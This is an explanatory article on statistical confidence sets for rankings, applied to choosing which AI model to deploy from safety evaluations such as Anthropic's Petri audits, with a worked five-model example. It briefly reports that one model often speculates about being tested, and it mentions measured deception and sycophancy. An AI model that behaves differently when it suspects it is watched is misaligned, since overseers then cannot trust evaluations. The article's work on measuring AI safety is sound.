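# Confidence sets for rankings and the choice of which AI model to deploy

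## What does it mean to call one AI model the safest of several?

A safety ranking orders several AI models by their scores on a common test of unsafe behavior. Developers publish such rankings when they release a model, and a company may use one to decide which model, or which version of its own model, to deploy. The scores come from a limited number of test situations, so they contain chance error, and the ranking can differ from the one that unlimited testing would produce. A confidence set for a rank expresses this uncertainty by giving a range of positions instead of a single one such as "first". The range is built to contain the model's real position with a stated probability, such as 95%.

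In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a testing tool named Petri and demonstrated it by ranking 14 models from several developers. Each Petri run starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation or behavior to test. An AI model acting as auditor then holds a conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools. Another AI model, the judge, scores the transcript on several scales, including deception, sycophancy and an overall scale for "misaligned behavior". The demonstration used 111 seed instructions. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the lowest-risk model on the overall scale, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 "by a slight margin".

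Lower scores are better, and in the announcement's chart they run from about 0.15 to about 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini all score near 0.15, and the difference that makes one of them "lowest" is barely visible. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) score between 0.42 and 0.44. The chart shows an error bar for every model, but the text of the announcement doesn't include the widths of the error bars or a test of the difference between the two best-scoring models.

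Newer versions of the tool and newer models have followed, and Anthropic has continued to report how models rank against one another. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January, raised the number of seed instructions to 181 and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed "similarly well" at the top. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported that in May a third version came out and Anthropic handed development to an independent nonprofit so that people would see the results as neutral. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gave results from 173 seed instructions, on which that model "appears to be tied" for best with other recent Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called that model "a slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 on the company's internal audit.

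### The population behind the score

People care about such an order because they expect it to hold outside the test. The 111 seed instructions represent a larger population of situations. For a customer-service assistant, the population might be every conversation it will have with customers next year. For Petri, it is vaguer, roughly all the scenarios of this kind that somebody could have written. A model's true score is the score it would get on the whole population. Calling one model the safest of several means claiming that its true score is better than that of every other model in the comparison.

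Calling one model the safest has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population of prompts, because the ranking can depend on it. Suppose two models each answer 500 medical prompts and 500 coding prompts. The first gives 5 unsafe medical answers and 15 unsafe coding answers, and the second gives 20 and 6. The first has fewer unsafe answers in total, 20 against 26, but in a product where 80% of requests concern code, the same rates would make 2.6% of its answers unsafe, compared with about 1.8% for the second. Anthropic concedes part of this point about Petri 2.0. It says the absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could plausibly provoke a given behavior, which is "largely arbitrary", so the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another. But when two models have different weak spots, their relative scores can also change with the mix of prompts.

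The choice of scale matters for the same reason. In the October results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score both overall and for sycophancy, but Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models for sycophancy without being among the four worst overall. Anthropic wrote that reducing behavior to numbers is "inherently reductive" and described the evaluation as very provisional. It also warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculates about whether it is being tested, which complicates any comparison with models that do so less.

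A more modest claim is that one model did better than another on these particular test items. In its work on measuring language models, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population from which the questions came. Anyone choosing a model to deploy needs to compare generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds chance error. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly in the population.

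### Five models, 1,000 prompts each

Petri's scores are averages of a judge's ratings. For simpler arithmetic, consider an invented example in which each answer is either safe or unsafe. A lab has five candidate models, A to E, and gives each 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the population it cares about. No answer influences another.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe rate | Standard error (percentage points) | Observed rank |
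|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2.0% | 0.44 | 1 |
| B | 26 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 2 |
| C | 37 | 3.7% | 0.60 | 3 |
| D | 48 | 4.8% | 0.68 | 4 |
| E | 90 | 9.0% | 0.90 | 5 |

The unsafe rate in the table is a sample mean, the average of the lab's observed results, with an unsafe answer counted as 1 and a safe one as 0. A's sample mean of 2.0% is an estimate of its true unsafe rate, which nobody knows. With another 1,000 prompts from the same population, A might have given 16 unsafe answers, or 25.

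The standard error measures how far the sample mean typically strays from the true score over such repetitions. In its simplest form, it is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. For yes-or-no results with rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the standard error for A is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. Because of the square root, the lab needs four times as many prompts to halve the standard error.

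An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the sample mean. For A, it runs from 1.1% to 2.9%. The 95% describes the method. If the lab repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain A's true rate. Statisticians call this probability the coverage of the interval.

Researchers usually use a hypothesis test to check a claim about the order of two models. The test assumes that A and B have the same true unsafe rate. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction. The observed gap is 0.6 percentage points. Its standard error combines those of the two rates, √(0.44² + 0.50²), which is about 0.67 points. The gap is therefore only about 0.9 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.37. By convention,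 a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is far from significant.

That does not show that A and B are equally safe, because these counts are compatible with a true difference of 0.6 points, no difference, or a small difference in B's favor. Failures are so rare that, if the two rates stayed as observed, the lab would need about 4,800 prompts per model before the p-value for this one pair fell to 0.05.

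A ranking of observed scores will still nearly always put one model first. If A and B both had a true unsafe rate of 2.3%, they would give exactly the same number of unsafe answers in only about 6% of repeated evaluations, and in the rest one of them would look safer. A lab could even enter a single model five times under five names and get a ranking with a first and a last place. So having a model in first place is not in itself evidence that the models differ. The evidence is the size of its lead compared with the standard error of that lead.

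A reader of the October 2025 announcement would want to make the same comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's Petri scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 111 situations. The standard error of its average would then be about 0.02. A lead well below that would be hard to tell from chance, unless the two models' scores rose and fell together from one situation to the next, which would make their difference vary less than either score alone. Two bars in a chart may therefore differ by "a slight margin" while the order of the true scores remains uncertain.

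### Rank and ties

A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose true score is strictly better. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*. They rank American neighborhoods by children's chances of moving up in income and countries by pupils' test results, but their method applies to anything whose performance can be estimated and compared.

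Their example for ties has seven true scores, with higher values better: (4, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 6). The 6 has no score above it and gets rank 1. The 4 has one score above it and gets rank 2. The three 3s each have two scores above them, the 6 and the 4, so they share rank 3. The two 1s have five scores above them and share rank 6. In the original order, the ranks are (2, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 1), and no score has rank 4, 5 or 7.

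Another convention gives tied models the worst position they might occupy, which is the number of models minus the number that are strictly worse. For the 3s that is 7 − 2 = 5, and any convention that places them from 3 to 5 is defensible. As Mogstad and colleagues point out, the choice matters little for their purposes, because the range they compute covers the whole span from the best to the worst possible position with the same stated probability. The choice does matter for a safety claim. Under the "strictly better" definition, two equally safe models can both hold rank 1, so a model at rank 1 may satisfy "no model is safer than ours" without satisfying the stronger claim "ours is safer than every other".

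Lower unsafe rates are better, so a model's rank is based on the number of models with a strictly lower true rate. The observed ranks in the five-model table use the same count, but with sample rates.

A model's rank depends only on whether its true score is above or below each rival's, not on the size of the difference. A large change in score can therefore leave a rank unchanged, while a small one can move it several places. In the tie example, the model with a true score of 4 could fall to 3.01 and stay second. If it then fell to 2.99, it would drop below all three models that score 3 and rank fifth. Similarly, if the true rates in the five-model table equaled the observed ones, E could cut its unsafe rate from 9.0% to 4.9% and still come last.

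Ranks estimated from noisy scores are unreliable when several models have nearly equal true scores, because an error far too small to matter for the scores themselves can completely rearrange the order. Near-ties are common at the top of safety evaluations, where several developers' best models behave well in most of the situations tested. A rank also doesn't show whether a model's lead is large enough to matter.

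### Three different questions

People who consult a ranking want to know different things. The developer of model C may want to know where C ranks, and whether it could be the second safest of the five or even the safest. A public body that publishes a league table is answerable for every line, so it needs the whole order to be right. A company that will deploy only one model mainly wants to know which is safest, and may not care how the others rank.

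Mogstad and colleagues treat these as distinct problems and construct a different kind of confidence set for each, since a guarantee about one model's rank is weaker than a guarantee about all the ranks at once. A's 20 unsafe answers against E's 90 are strong evidence that A is safer than E, but 20 against B's 26 is little evidence that A is safer than B. An evaluation may therefore settle which of the five models is worst but not which is best.

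## What does a confidence set for a rank promise?

The developer of model C, the public body and the company need guarantees that Mogstad and colleagues define as probabilities over repeated evaluations. In the formulas below, *r*ⱼ is the true rank of model *j*, and α is the error probability that the evaluator accepts, usually 5%.

### One model, the whole table or the top places

A marginal rank set concerns a single model, which the evaluator names before seeing any results. It is a set of ranks *R*ⱼ, computed from the scores, that satisfies

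P(*r*ⱼ ∈ *R*ⱼ) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee suits the developer of C, who wants to know where their own model ranks. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) give an example in *csranks*, a guide to their software for such calculations. Among 37 countries ranked by their pupils' mathematics results in the 2018 PISA test, the United Kingdom came 13th, and its 95% marginal set runs from 7th to 23rd.

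Simultaneous rank sets consist of one set per model, and they all have to be right together:

P(*r*ⱼ ∈ *R*ⱼ for every model *j*) ≥ 1 − α.

A public body that wants to know whether a published table is right needs this guarantee. In the mathematics ranking, Colombia's simultaneous set contains only last place, but Germany's runs from 7th to 24th, so the table is informative at the bottom but much less so in the middle.

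For the company that asks "which candidates are still in the running?", the answer is a set of models instead of a set of ranks. The company picks a number τ, and the set *J* has to include every model whose true rank is τ or better:

P({*j* : *r*ⱼ ≤ τ} ⊆ *J*) ≥ 1 − α.

With τ = 1, this is a best-model set. If A and B tie for safest, both have to be in it. The guarantee covers only omissions, so a set that lists all five candidates always satisfies it, and the company learns only from which models are left out. In the PISA example, 12 countries could be among the top five in mathematics.

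### What the 95% describes

If the lab in the five-model example names B in advance, B's 95% marginal set contains ranks 1 to 3. As with the confidence interval for A's unsafe rate, the 95% is the coverage of the procedure. It isn't the probability that B is among the three safest, because B's true rank is a fixed number that either lies in the set or doesn't. This distinction is easy to lose, as when Chetverikov and colleagues themselves write that "with approximately 95% probability, the true rank of Colombia is 37".

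The difference matters when the evaluator has other knowledge about the models. Suppose a lab compares two entries that are really the same model, and by chance one copy gives so many more unsafe answers that its confidence set excludes rank 1. Both copies are tied for rank 1, so that set is certainly wrong, even though the procedure has 95% coverage. An evaluator who wants a probability for one particular model would need a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about how much models differ.

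A wide set is also easy to misread. A range from 1 to 5 means that the evaluation has not ruled out any of the five positions. It doesn't mean that they are equally plausible, or that the model has a fair chance of being the safest.

A 95% confidence set for a rank should contain the true rank at least 95% of the time, though this guarantee is approximate when samples are small. Mogstad and colleagues require the approximation to hold even for the least favorable true scores, including exact ties and near-ties. In one of their simulations with 25 neighborhoods, the 95% marginal set contained the true rank in 94.2% of runs when all neighborhoods were equal, and in practically every run when they differed by only a quarter as much as in the real data.

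### When the results choose the model

A marginal set loses its guarantee if people use the results to choose which model to discuss, as they usually do. A press release, for example, is about the model that came first, which nobody knew in advance. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) construct marginal rank sets for AI models and warn that marginal coverage is "not sufficient to support selection after ranking".

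A ranking of 14 models, the number in Anthropic's October 2025 comparison, could give a 95% marginal set for each model. If each set is wrong 5% of the time, the probability that all 14 are right could be anywhere from 30%, when the errors never coincide, to 95%, when they always do. It would be about 49% (0.95¹⁴) if the sets were independent, but sets from one evaluation are not, because each one depends on the other models' scores. Readers are also drawn to models that stand out, and a chance error that moves a model far up or down makes it stand out. The sets that attract attention are therefore more likely than the rest to be wrong.

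The size of this effect is easiest to calculate for ten equally safe models. Assume that their scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard error. An evaluator who tests every pair separately makes 45 comparisons. The usual critical value is 1.96, meaning that a pair counts as resolved when its difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. At least one pair will pass if the best and the worst score are far enough apart. The standard error of a difference is √2 times that of a single score, so the question is how often the range of ten standard normal variables (the largest minus the smallest) exceeds 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77. The probability is

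1 − 10 ∫ φ(*x*) [Φ(*x* + 2.77) − Φ(*x*)]⁹ d*x* ≈ 0.63,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. Here *x* is the smallest of the ten values, and the bracket is the probability that another value lies between *x* and *x* + 2.77. In nearly two evaluations out of three, then, the evaluator would report a difference in safety where none exists.

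The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false statement in a family of comparisons. A multiplicity correction reduces this rate by raising the critical value, and how much the value must rise depends on which comparisons are in the family.

| Comparisons that the correction covers | Critical value | Chance of declaring the first-placed of ten equal models safer than the last-placed |
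|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 63% |
| The 9 that involve one model named in advance | 2.69 | 18% |
| All 45 | 3.16 | 5% |

A marginal set corrects for nine comparisons. It wrongly excludes rank 1 in about 2.5% of evaluations for a model named in advance, but in 18% for whichever model came last. The rate is higher for the last-placed model because the gap between it and the first-placed model is the largest of the 45 pairwise gaps.

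Selection makes ordinary confidence intervals least reliable when the candidates are close. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the true score of whichever candidate came first. The intervals contained that score in less than 1% of runs when the candidates didn't differ, in 78% when they differed moderately and in 89% when they differed strongly. Selection has little effect when differences are strong because chance rarely changes which candidate comes first.

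### Why simultaneous sets allow a later choice

Simultaneous rank sets remain valid for any model that someone picks after seeing the results. With probability at least 95%, every set in the table contains its model's true rank, so the picked model's set has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Neufeld and colleagues make this argument for confidence intervals in general, and it also holds for a subset of several models. It applies whether someone picks the winner, the three worst or the result that best suits their marketing.

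The method of Mogstad and colleagues also produces a list of resolved pairs, and the same guarantee limits the chance of any error in that list to at most 5%. A company that can license only B, D and E can therefore ignore the other two models and count the resolved pairs among these three. But the guarantee covers only selections from the comparisons it was calculated for. If an evaluator ranks models separately for deception and for sycophancy, each with its own 95% guarantee, and a developer quotes whichever ranking is more flattering, neither guarantee covers that choice.

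Simultaneous sets are usually wider than marginal ones. In the five-model example, B's observed unsafe rate is 2.2 percentage points below D's, a gap of 2.6 standard errors. A marginal set for B requires a gap of about 2.5 standard errors before D counts as worse, while simultaneous sets require about 2.7, so B's range grows from ranks 1 to 3 to ranks 1 to 4. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 language models on subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its simultaneous sets had to account for 210 directional comparisons, since "X beats Y" and "Y beats X" count separately, whereas a marginal set for one model involves only 28. The simultaneous sets were wider there, but the two kinds of set can also be identical, as Mogstad and colleagues found in an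 example with five American commuting zones.

Simultaneous coverage is still an average over all evaluations, so it can be lower in some of them. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which higher scores were better, one candidate had a true score of 4, and all others had 0. The standard error was 1. They computed 90% intervals corrected for the number of candidates. The winner's interval contained its true score in 98% of all runs. It almost always did so when the best candidate had won, but only 81% of the time on average when another candidate had won. An organization that relies on such intervals is therefore overconfident when it has adopted the wrong candidate.

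Some statisticians prefer a conditional guarantee, which gives the stated coverage separately for each possible winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that this guarantee is strictly stronger and that simultaneous coverage doesn't provide it. Neufeld and colleagues favor it, but concede that it can be so strict that almost nothing can be concluded from the data. Their simulation concerns scores, and ranks can behave differently. Even so, simultaneous rank sets aren't guaranteed to have 95% coverage among the evaluations in which an inferior model came first.

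### False differences and wrong directions

An evaluator comparing two models can declare a difference when they are equally safe, or declare the less safe one better. The second mistake, called a directional error, is more serious for a deployment decision because users then get the more dangerous model. The first makes a public claim untrue but exposes nobody to additional harm.

Either mistake can make a rank set wrong. Mogstad and colleagues therefore work with the "mixed directional" familywise error rate, the probability of making at least one mistake of either kind. They prove that the coverage of their rank sets is at least one minus this rate. Limiting false rejections of "A and B are equal" isn't enough in general, because ranking A and B also means deciding which is safer.

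### Weaker guarantees

Requiring a table to contain no errors makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the true unsafe rates of A and C are the observed 2.0% and 3.7%. With 1,000 prompts per model, a lab that planned only this comparison would detect the difference in about 63% of evaluations. Correcting for all pairs among five models would lower that to 33%, and among 14 models to 14%.

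Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected proportion of false statements among those a researcher makes. If an evaluator of 14 models resolves 60 of the 91 pairs, a false discovery rate of 5% corresponds to about three false statements. The false discovery rate equals the familywise rate when all models are equal, so the evaluator gains nothing in that case. When some models differ, the false discovery rate is smaller than the familywise rate, and a method that limits only the former can resolve more pairs.

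That is reasonable for an overview of many models, where readers look for a general pattern. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which grades firms on discrimination, takes a similar approach. It reports a "discordance rate", the expected share of differently graded pairs that are in the wrong order. Unlike the coverage of a confidence set, this rate is a Bayesian quantity and depends on a prior assumption about the firms.

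The false discovery rate is a poor safeguard for a claim about first place, because correct claims from easy comparisons lower the proportion that are false. Suppose A, B, C and D are equally safe and E is much less safe. Every evaluation produces a table that correctly ranks E below each of the other four, but a quarter of the tables also contain a false claim that A is safer than B. One of the five claims in those tables is false, so the expected proportion of false claims across all evaluations is ¼ × ⅕, or 5%. This meets a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, even though one evaluation in four misleads readers about the top models.

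For a company that will deploy one model, it makes more sense to limit errors among the selected models. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) credits Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2005 work with separating this aim from simultaneous coverage. Their false coverage rate is the expected share of wrong intervals among the selected ones. If the company always selects exactly one model, the rate is the probability that the set for that model is wrong. Simultaneous sets keep this rate below 5%, but keeping it below 5% doesn't guarantee simultaneous coverage, and a method that limits errors only among selected models can give narrower sets.

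### When 5% is too strict or too lax

A 5% familywise error rate is too strict when overlooking a difference does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to examine C more closely before release. It loses a few days of work if the alarm is false, but may release a worse model if it misses a real problem. The lab could accept an error rate of 10% or 20% at this stage, or plan only one comparison, between C and the model now in use, which needs no correction for the other candidates.

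The same rate may be too lax when a lab relies on the ranking to remove a safeguard or to release a model to millions of people. Errors also accumulate across tables. If a developer publishes 20 independent tables, each with a 5% chance of containing a false statement, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The familywise rate also gives every error the same weight, so ranking A and B in the wrong order counts as much as declaring E safer than A, although E gave more than four times as many unsafe answers as A.

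A stricter level doesn't always change the conclusion. At 1%, the critical value for comparing all pairs of five models rises from about 2.7 to 3.3. A's lead over D is 3.5 standard errors, so the lab could still say that A is safer than D.

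## How is a confidence set for ranks computed?

A model's rank depends only on whether its true unsafe rate is above or below that of each other model. Mogstad and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each difference between models, and make the intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true differences. They then count how many other models are clearly better and how many are clearly worse.

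### From differences to ranks

Let θⱼ be the true unsafe rate of model *j* and θ̂ⱼ its observed rate. For each rival *k*, the evaluator computes the interval

(θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ) ± *c* × *s*ⱼₖ,

where *s*ⱼₖ is the standard error of the difference and *c* is the critical value. If the whole interval lies above zero, model *j* has the higher unsafe rate and the rival counts as better. If the whole interval lies below zero, the rival counts as worse. If the interval contains zero, the pair remains unresolved. When *b* rivals count as better and *w* as worse among *p* models, the rank set of model *j* runs from *b* + 1 to *p* − *w*.

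In the five-model example, with a critical value of 2.50, model D's unsafe rate exceeds A's by 0.8 to 4.8 percentage points and B's by 0.1 to 4.3 points, so A and B both count as better than D. The difference from C runs from −1.2 to 3.4 points, which includes zero, so C counts as neither better nor worse. The difference from E runs from −7.0 to −1.4 points, so E counts as worse. With *b* = 2 and *w* = 1, D's rank set contains ranks 3 and 4.

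If every interval contains the true difference, the *b* rivals that count as better than model *j* do have lower unsafe rates, so the rank of model *j* is at least *b* + 1. The *w* rivals that count as worse likewise have higher unsafe rates, so at most *p* − 1 − *w* models can be strictly better, and the rank is at most *p* − *w*. The true rank therefore lies in the set whenever all the intervals contain the true differences, which happens with probability of at least 95%.

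For a marginal set, only the *p* − 1 intervals that involve the chosen model must be correct simultaneously. For simultaneous sets, the intervals for all pairs must be, and the same argument then applies to every model at once.

A rank set can be right even when some intervals are wrong. An interval that misses the true difference still orders the two models correctly if it lies on the correct side of zero. The rank sets' coverage is therefore often above 95%. It approaches 100% in large samples if no two models tie, and it falls to 95% when all the models are equal.

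### Finding the critical value

All the intervals contain the true differences exactly when the largest standardized error is no greater than *c*. This error is

*T* = max |(θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ) − (θⱼ − θₖ)| / *s*ⱼₖ,

where the maximum runs over the comparisons that have to be right together. The critical value should therefore be the 95% quantile of *T*, the value that *T* stays below in 95% of evaluations.

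The true rates are unknown, so nobody can observe *T*, but an evaluator can simulate its distribution because *T* contains only errors. The simulation is a bootstrap, a method that uses the observed data in place of the unknown population. In the version Chetverikov and colleagues describe, the computer draws a random error for each model from a normal distribution with that model's standard error, divides the difference between each pair of errors by *s*ⱼₖ, and records the largest absolute value. After many repetitions, the 95% quantile of the recorded values serves as *c*.

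An evaluator who has the individual answers can resample those instead. The two versions gave very similar results in simulations by Mogstad and colleagues. Resampling the ranks themselves is simpler, but the resulting confidence sets fall short of the promised coverage when models are nearly tied.

### The five models

The standard error of each difference combines the standard errors of the two rates, as in the earlier comparison of A and B. If all the models answer the same prompts, it also includes a covariance term. The table compares each standardized difference (the difference divided by its standard error) with three critical values: 1.96 without correction, 2.50 for one model against its four rivals, and 2.81 for all ten pairs.

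| Pair | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | Standardized difference | Critical values exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.90 | none |
| A and C | 1.7 | 0.74 | 2.29 | 1.96 |
| A and D | 2.8 | 0.81 | 3.47 | all |
| A and E | 7.0 | 1.01 | 6.95 | all |
| B and C | 1.1 | 0.78 | 1.41 | none |
| B and D | 2.2 | 0.84 | 2.61 | 1.96 and 2.50 |
| B and E | 6.4 | 1.04 | 6.18 | all |
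| C and D | 1.1 | 0.90 | 1.22 | none |
| C and E | 5.3 | 1.08 | 4.89 | all |
| D and E | 4.2 | 1.13 | 3.72 | all |

Counting the resolved pairs for each model gives the rank sets.

| Model | Uncorrected (1.96) | Marginal (2.50) | Simultaneous (2.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
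| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The uncorrected column makes the ranks look more certain than they are. It excludes C from first place because the difference between A and C is significant without a correction. But if all five models were equally safe, a critical value of 1.96 would produce at least one false difference in about 29% of evaluations. With a correction, the lab can still say that E is the least safe of the five and that A is safer than D. It can't name the safest model, and C could hold any rank except the last.

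The resolved pairs also give a lower bound on "rankability", which *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) defines as the proportion of pairs whose true performances differ. Five of the lab's ten pairs exceed 2.81, so we can be 95% confident that at least half of the pairs differ in true performance.

### Bonferroni, Tukey and Dunnett

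The values 2.50 and 2.81 come from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error probability equally among the comparisons. With ten pairs, each comparison gets 0.5%. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% regardless of how the comparisons depend on one another.

The Bonferroni correction is slightly too cautious when comparisons share a model. If model A receives easy prompts, it looks too good against all four rivals. Errors therefore tend to occur together, and the probability of at least one error is lower than the sum of the individual error probabilities. Tukey's method accounts for this by using the exact distribution of the largest difference among equally precise, normally distributed scores. For five models, it lowers the critical value from 2.81 to 2.73. Dunnett's method does the same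 for comparisons between one model and all the others, and with four rivals it lowers the critical value from 2.50 to 2.44.

The simulated quantile of Mogstad and colleagues generalizes both methods, because it requires neither normal data nor equal standard errors. In the five-model example, the choice of method makes no difference. B and D are 2.61 standard errors apart, which is above both marginal critical values and below both simultaneous ones, and no other pair's difference is close to any of these four values.

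### Stepwise methods and the direction of a difference

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni by testing the comparisons in order, from the smallest p-value to the largest. The smallest must be at or below the Bonferroni threshold, α divided by the number of comparisons *m*. If it is, the next must be at or below α/(*m* − 1), then α/(*m* − 2), and so on until one fails. The method resolves at least as many pairs as Bonferroni and still limits the familywise error rate to α.

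If the lab applied Holm's method to the ten hypotheses that two models are equally safe, it would easily reject five of them, the four that involve E and the one that compares A and D. Five hypotheses would remain, so the next rejection would require a p-value below 1%, which corresponds to a critical value of 2.58. The test statistic for B and D is 2.61, so the lab would reject that hypothesis too. B's simultaneous confidence set would then shrink to ranks 1 to 3, and D's to ranks 3 and 4.

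This gain isn't safe, because Holm's guarantee doesn't cover directional errors. If A and D differ, rejecting their equality is correct, and the method stops reserving any error probability for this pair, even though the lab may still declare the wrong model safer. Mogstad and colleagues cite Shaffer's 1980 result that such a procedure does not, in general, control directional errors. Al Mohamad and colleagues rejected stepwise versions of Tukey's method for a similar reason. They note that some authors believe these versions protect against directional errors, but that nobody has proved it.

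The remedy is to test each direction separately. Ten pairs give 20 one-sided statements, such as "B is safer than D" and "D is safer than B". When a test establishes that A is safer than D, only that statement leaves the list, not its opposite. After five statements have been established, 15 remain, and the next needs a one-sided p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.33%. The corresponding critical value is 2.71, so the order of B and D remains unresolved.

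The precaution also widens A's marginal set. With four two-sided hypotheses, Holm's method would require a difference of only 2.24 standard errors between A and C after separating A from D and E, and so would place A first or second. With eight one-sided statements, it requires 2.39, so A's set stays at ranks 1 to 3.

Mogstad and colleagues use a stepdown method by Romano and Wolf that combines Holm's steps with the simulated quantile. At each step, the computer finds the largest standardized error among the remaining statements, so the critical value falls as the list gets shorter. For the lab, the critical value starts at about 2.7 and falls to about 2.62 after the five clear pairs are removed. The pair B and D, at 2.61, falls just below it.

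The miss is so narrow that the precision of the simulation matters. Mogstad and colleagues used 1,000 draws in their simulations. With that many draws, a critical value near 2.62 has a random error of about 0.04, so two analysts with the same data could publish different rank sets for B and D. With 100,000 draws, the error is about 0.004, and the computation still takes very little time.

In most of the simulations, the stepdown sets were only slightly smaller than the one-step sets, although in one design they were considerably smaller. The lab's example is unusual in having a pair so close to the threshold.

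### One-sided sets

A developer may want to show only that its model ranks no lower than some position. One-sided intervals are enough for that, and they have smaller critical values because the evaluator gives up any claim that a rival is better. For A against four rivals, the one-sided Bonferroni value is 2.24. A leads C by 2.29 standard errors, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that A ranks first or second.

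This is a stronger statement than the two-sided marginal set supports, and it is valid only if the developer chose the model and the direction before seeing the results. Stepwise testing is simpler here because the evaluator makes no statements in the opposite direction, so ordinary control of false rejections is enough.

### The csranks software

The R package csranks computes marginal, simultaneous and one-sided rank sets, including the stepdown improvement. Its inputs are the models' scores and their covariance matrix. If the scores are independent, this matrix has the squared standard errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The package gives rank 1 to the largest score by default, so a lab comparing rates of unsafe answers can enter them with a minus sign to give rank 1 to the lowest rate.

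Chetverikov and colleagues say the only other software they know of for these calculations is ICRanks, which implements the methods of Al Mohamad and colleagues. It computes only simultaneous sets and assumes independent, normally distributed scores.

### Exact methods for rare failures

The critical values above assume that the errors in the scores are roughly normal. That is reasonable for 20 or more unsafe answers, but not for two or three. Suppose one model gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts and another gives five. The first has an estimated standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. The usual formula puts the models 2.24 standard errors apart, with a p-value of 0.025. But if the models were equally safe, each of the five unsafe answers would be equally likely to come from either of them. The probability that all five come from the same model is 2 × (½)⁵, or about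 0.06, so the difference isn't significant even without a correction.

Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2025), in *Finite- and large-sample inference for ranks using multinomial data with an application*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They rank political parties in a survey where each respondent names one party. If *X*ⱼ respondents name party *j* and *X*ₖ name party *k*, let *s* be the sum of the two counts. Given *s*, the count *X*ⱼ follows a binomial distribution, as if someone had tossed a coin *s* times. The coin is fair if the parties have equal support. The p-value for the statement that party *j* has more support than party *k* is therefore

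2⁻ˢ × Σ C(*s*, *i*), summed from *i* = *X*ⱼ to *s*,

where C(*s*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *s*. Holm's method then combines the p-values for all the one-sided statements, and the counting works as before. The resulting rank sets have at least 95% coverage at any sample size, however rare the events are.

B and D gave 74 unsafe answers in total, 48 of them from D. The formula gives a p-value of 0.0070, compared with 0.0045 from the normal approximation. Unlike in a survey, each model answered its own 1,000 prompts and so could give at most 1,000 unsafe answers. Fisher's exact test accounts for this and gives 0.0062. That is just below 0.00625 (0.05/8), the largest p-value allowed for a marginal set with the Bonferroni correction, so B's marginal set is still ranks 1 to 3. The simultaneous sets don't change either.

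Exact methods can give narrower confidence sets than a bootstrap, as well as safer ones. In Greater Melbourne, 234 respondents chose among seven categories, and only three respondents in total chose the two smallest. Bootstrap resamples often include nobody who chose either category. If the bootstrap recomputes the standard error in every resample, the estimate is then zero and the critical value becomes infinite. In the analysis by Bazylik and colleagues, the 95% bootstrap sets for both categories covered the whole ranking, while the exact sets contained only three ranks each. For the Greens, with 9% support, the exact set contained only rank 4, while the bootstrap set ran from 3 to 7.

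The comparison across the eight most populous territories was less one-sided. The bootstrap with recomputed standard errors gave a wider marginal set than the exact method in 48% of cases and a narrower one in 1.5%. A bootstrap that doesn't divide by the standard error gave a wider set in 29% of cases and a narrower one in 12%. When Bazylik and colleagues merged the small parties into one category, this second bootstrap never gave a wider simultaneous set than the exact method. But a lab can't merge its candidates, so an exact method is the better choice when failures are very rare.

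Rank sets can have good coverage even when the intervals they are built from do not. In a further simulation with at most 20 respondents and categories that only 1% of people chose, there were cases where the bootstrap intervals for the differences were all correct in 40% of runs or fewer. The rank sets built from those intervals still had at least 95% coverage, because the intervals rarely led to a wrong claim about the sign of a difference. This simulation covered only one design with three categories, whereas the exact method's coverage is proven.

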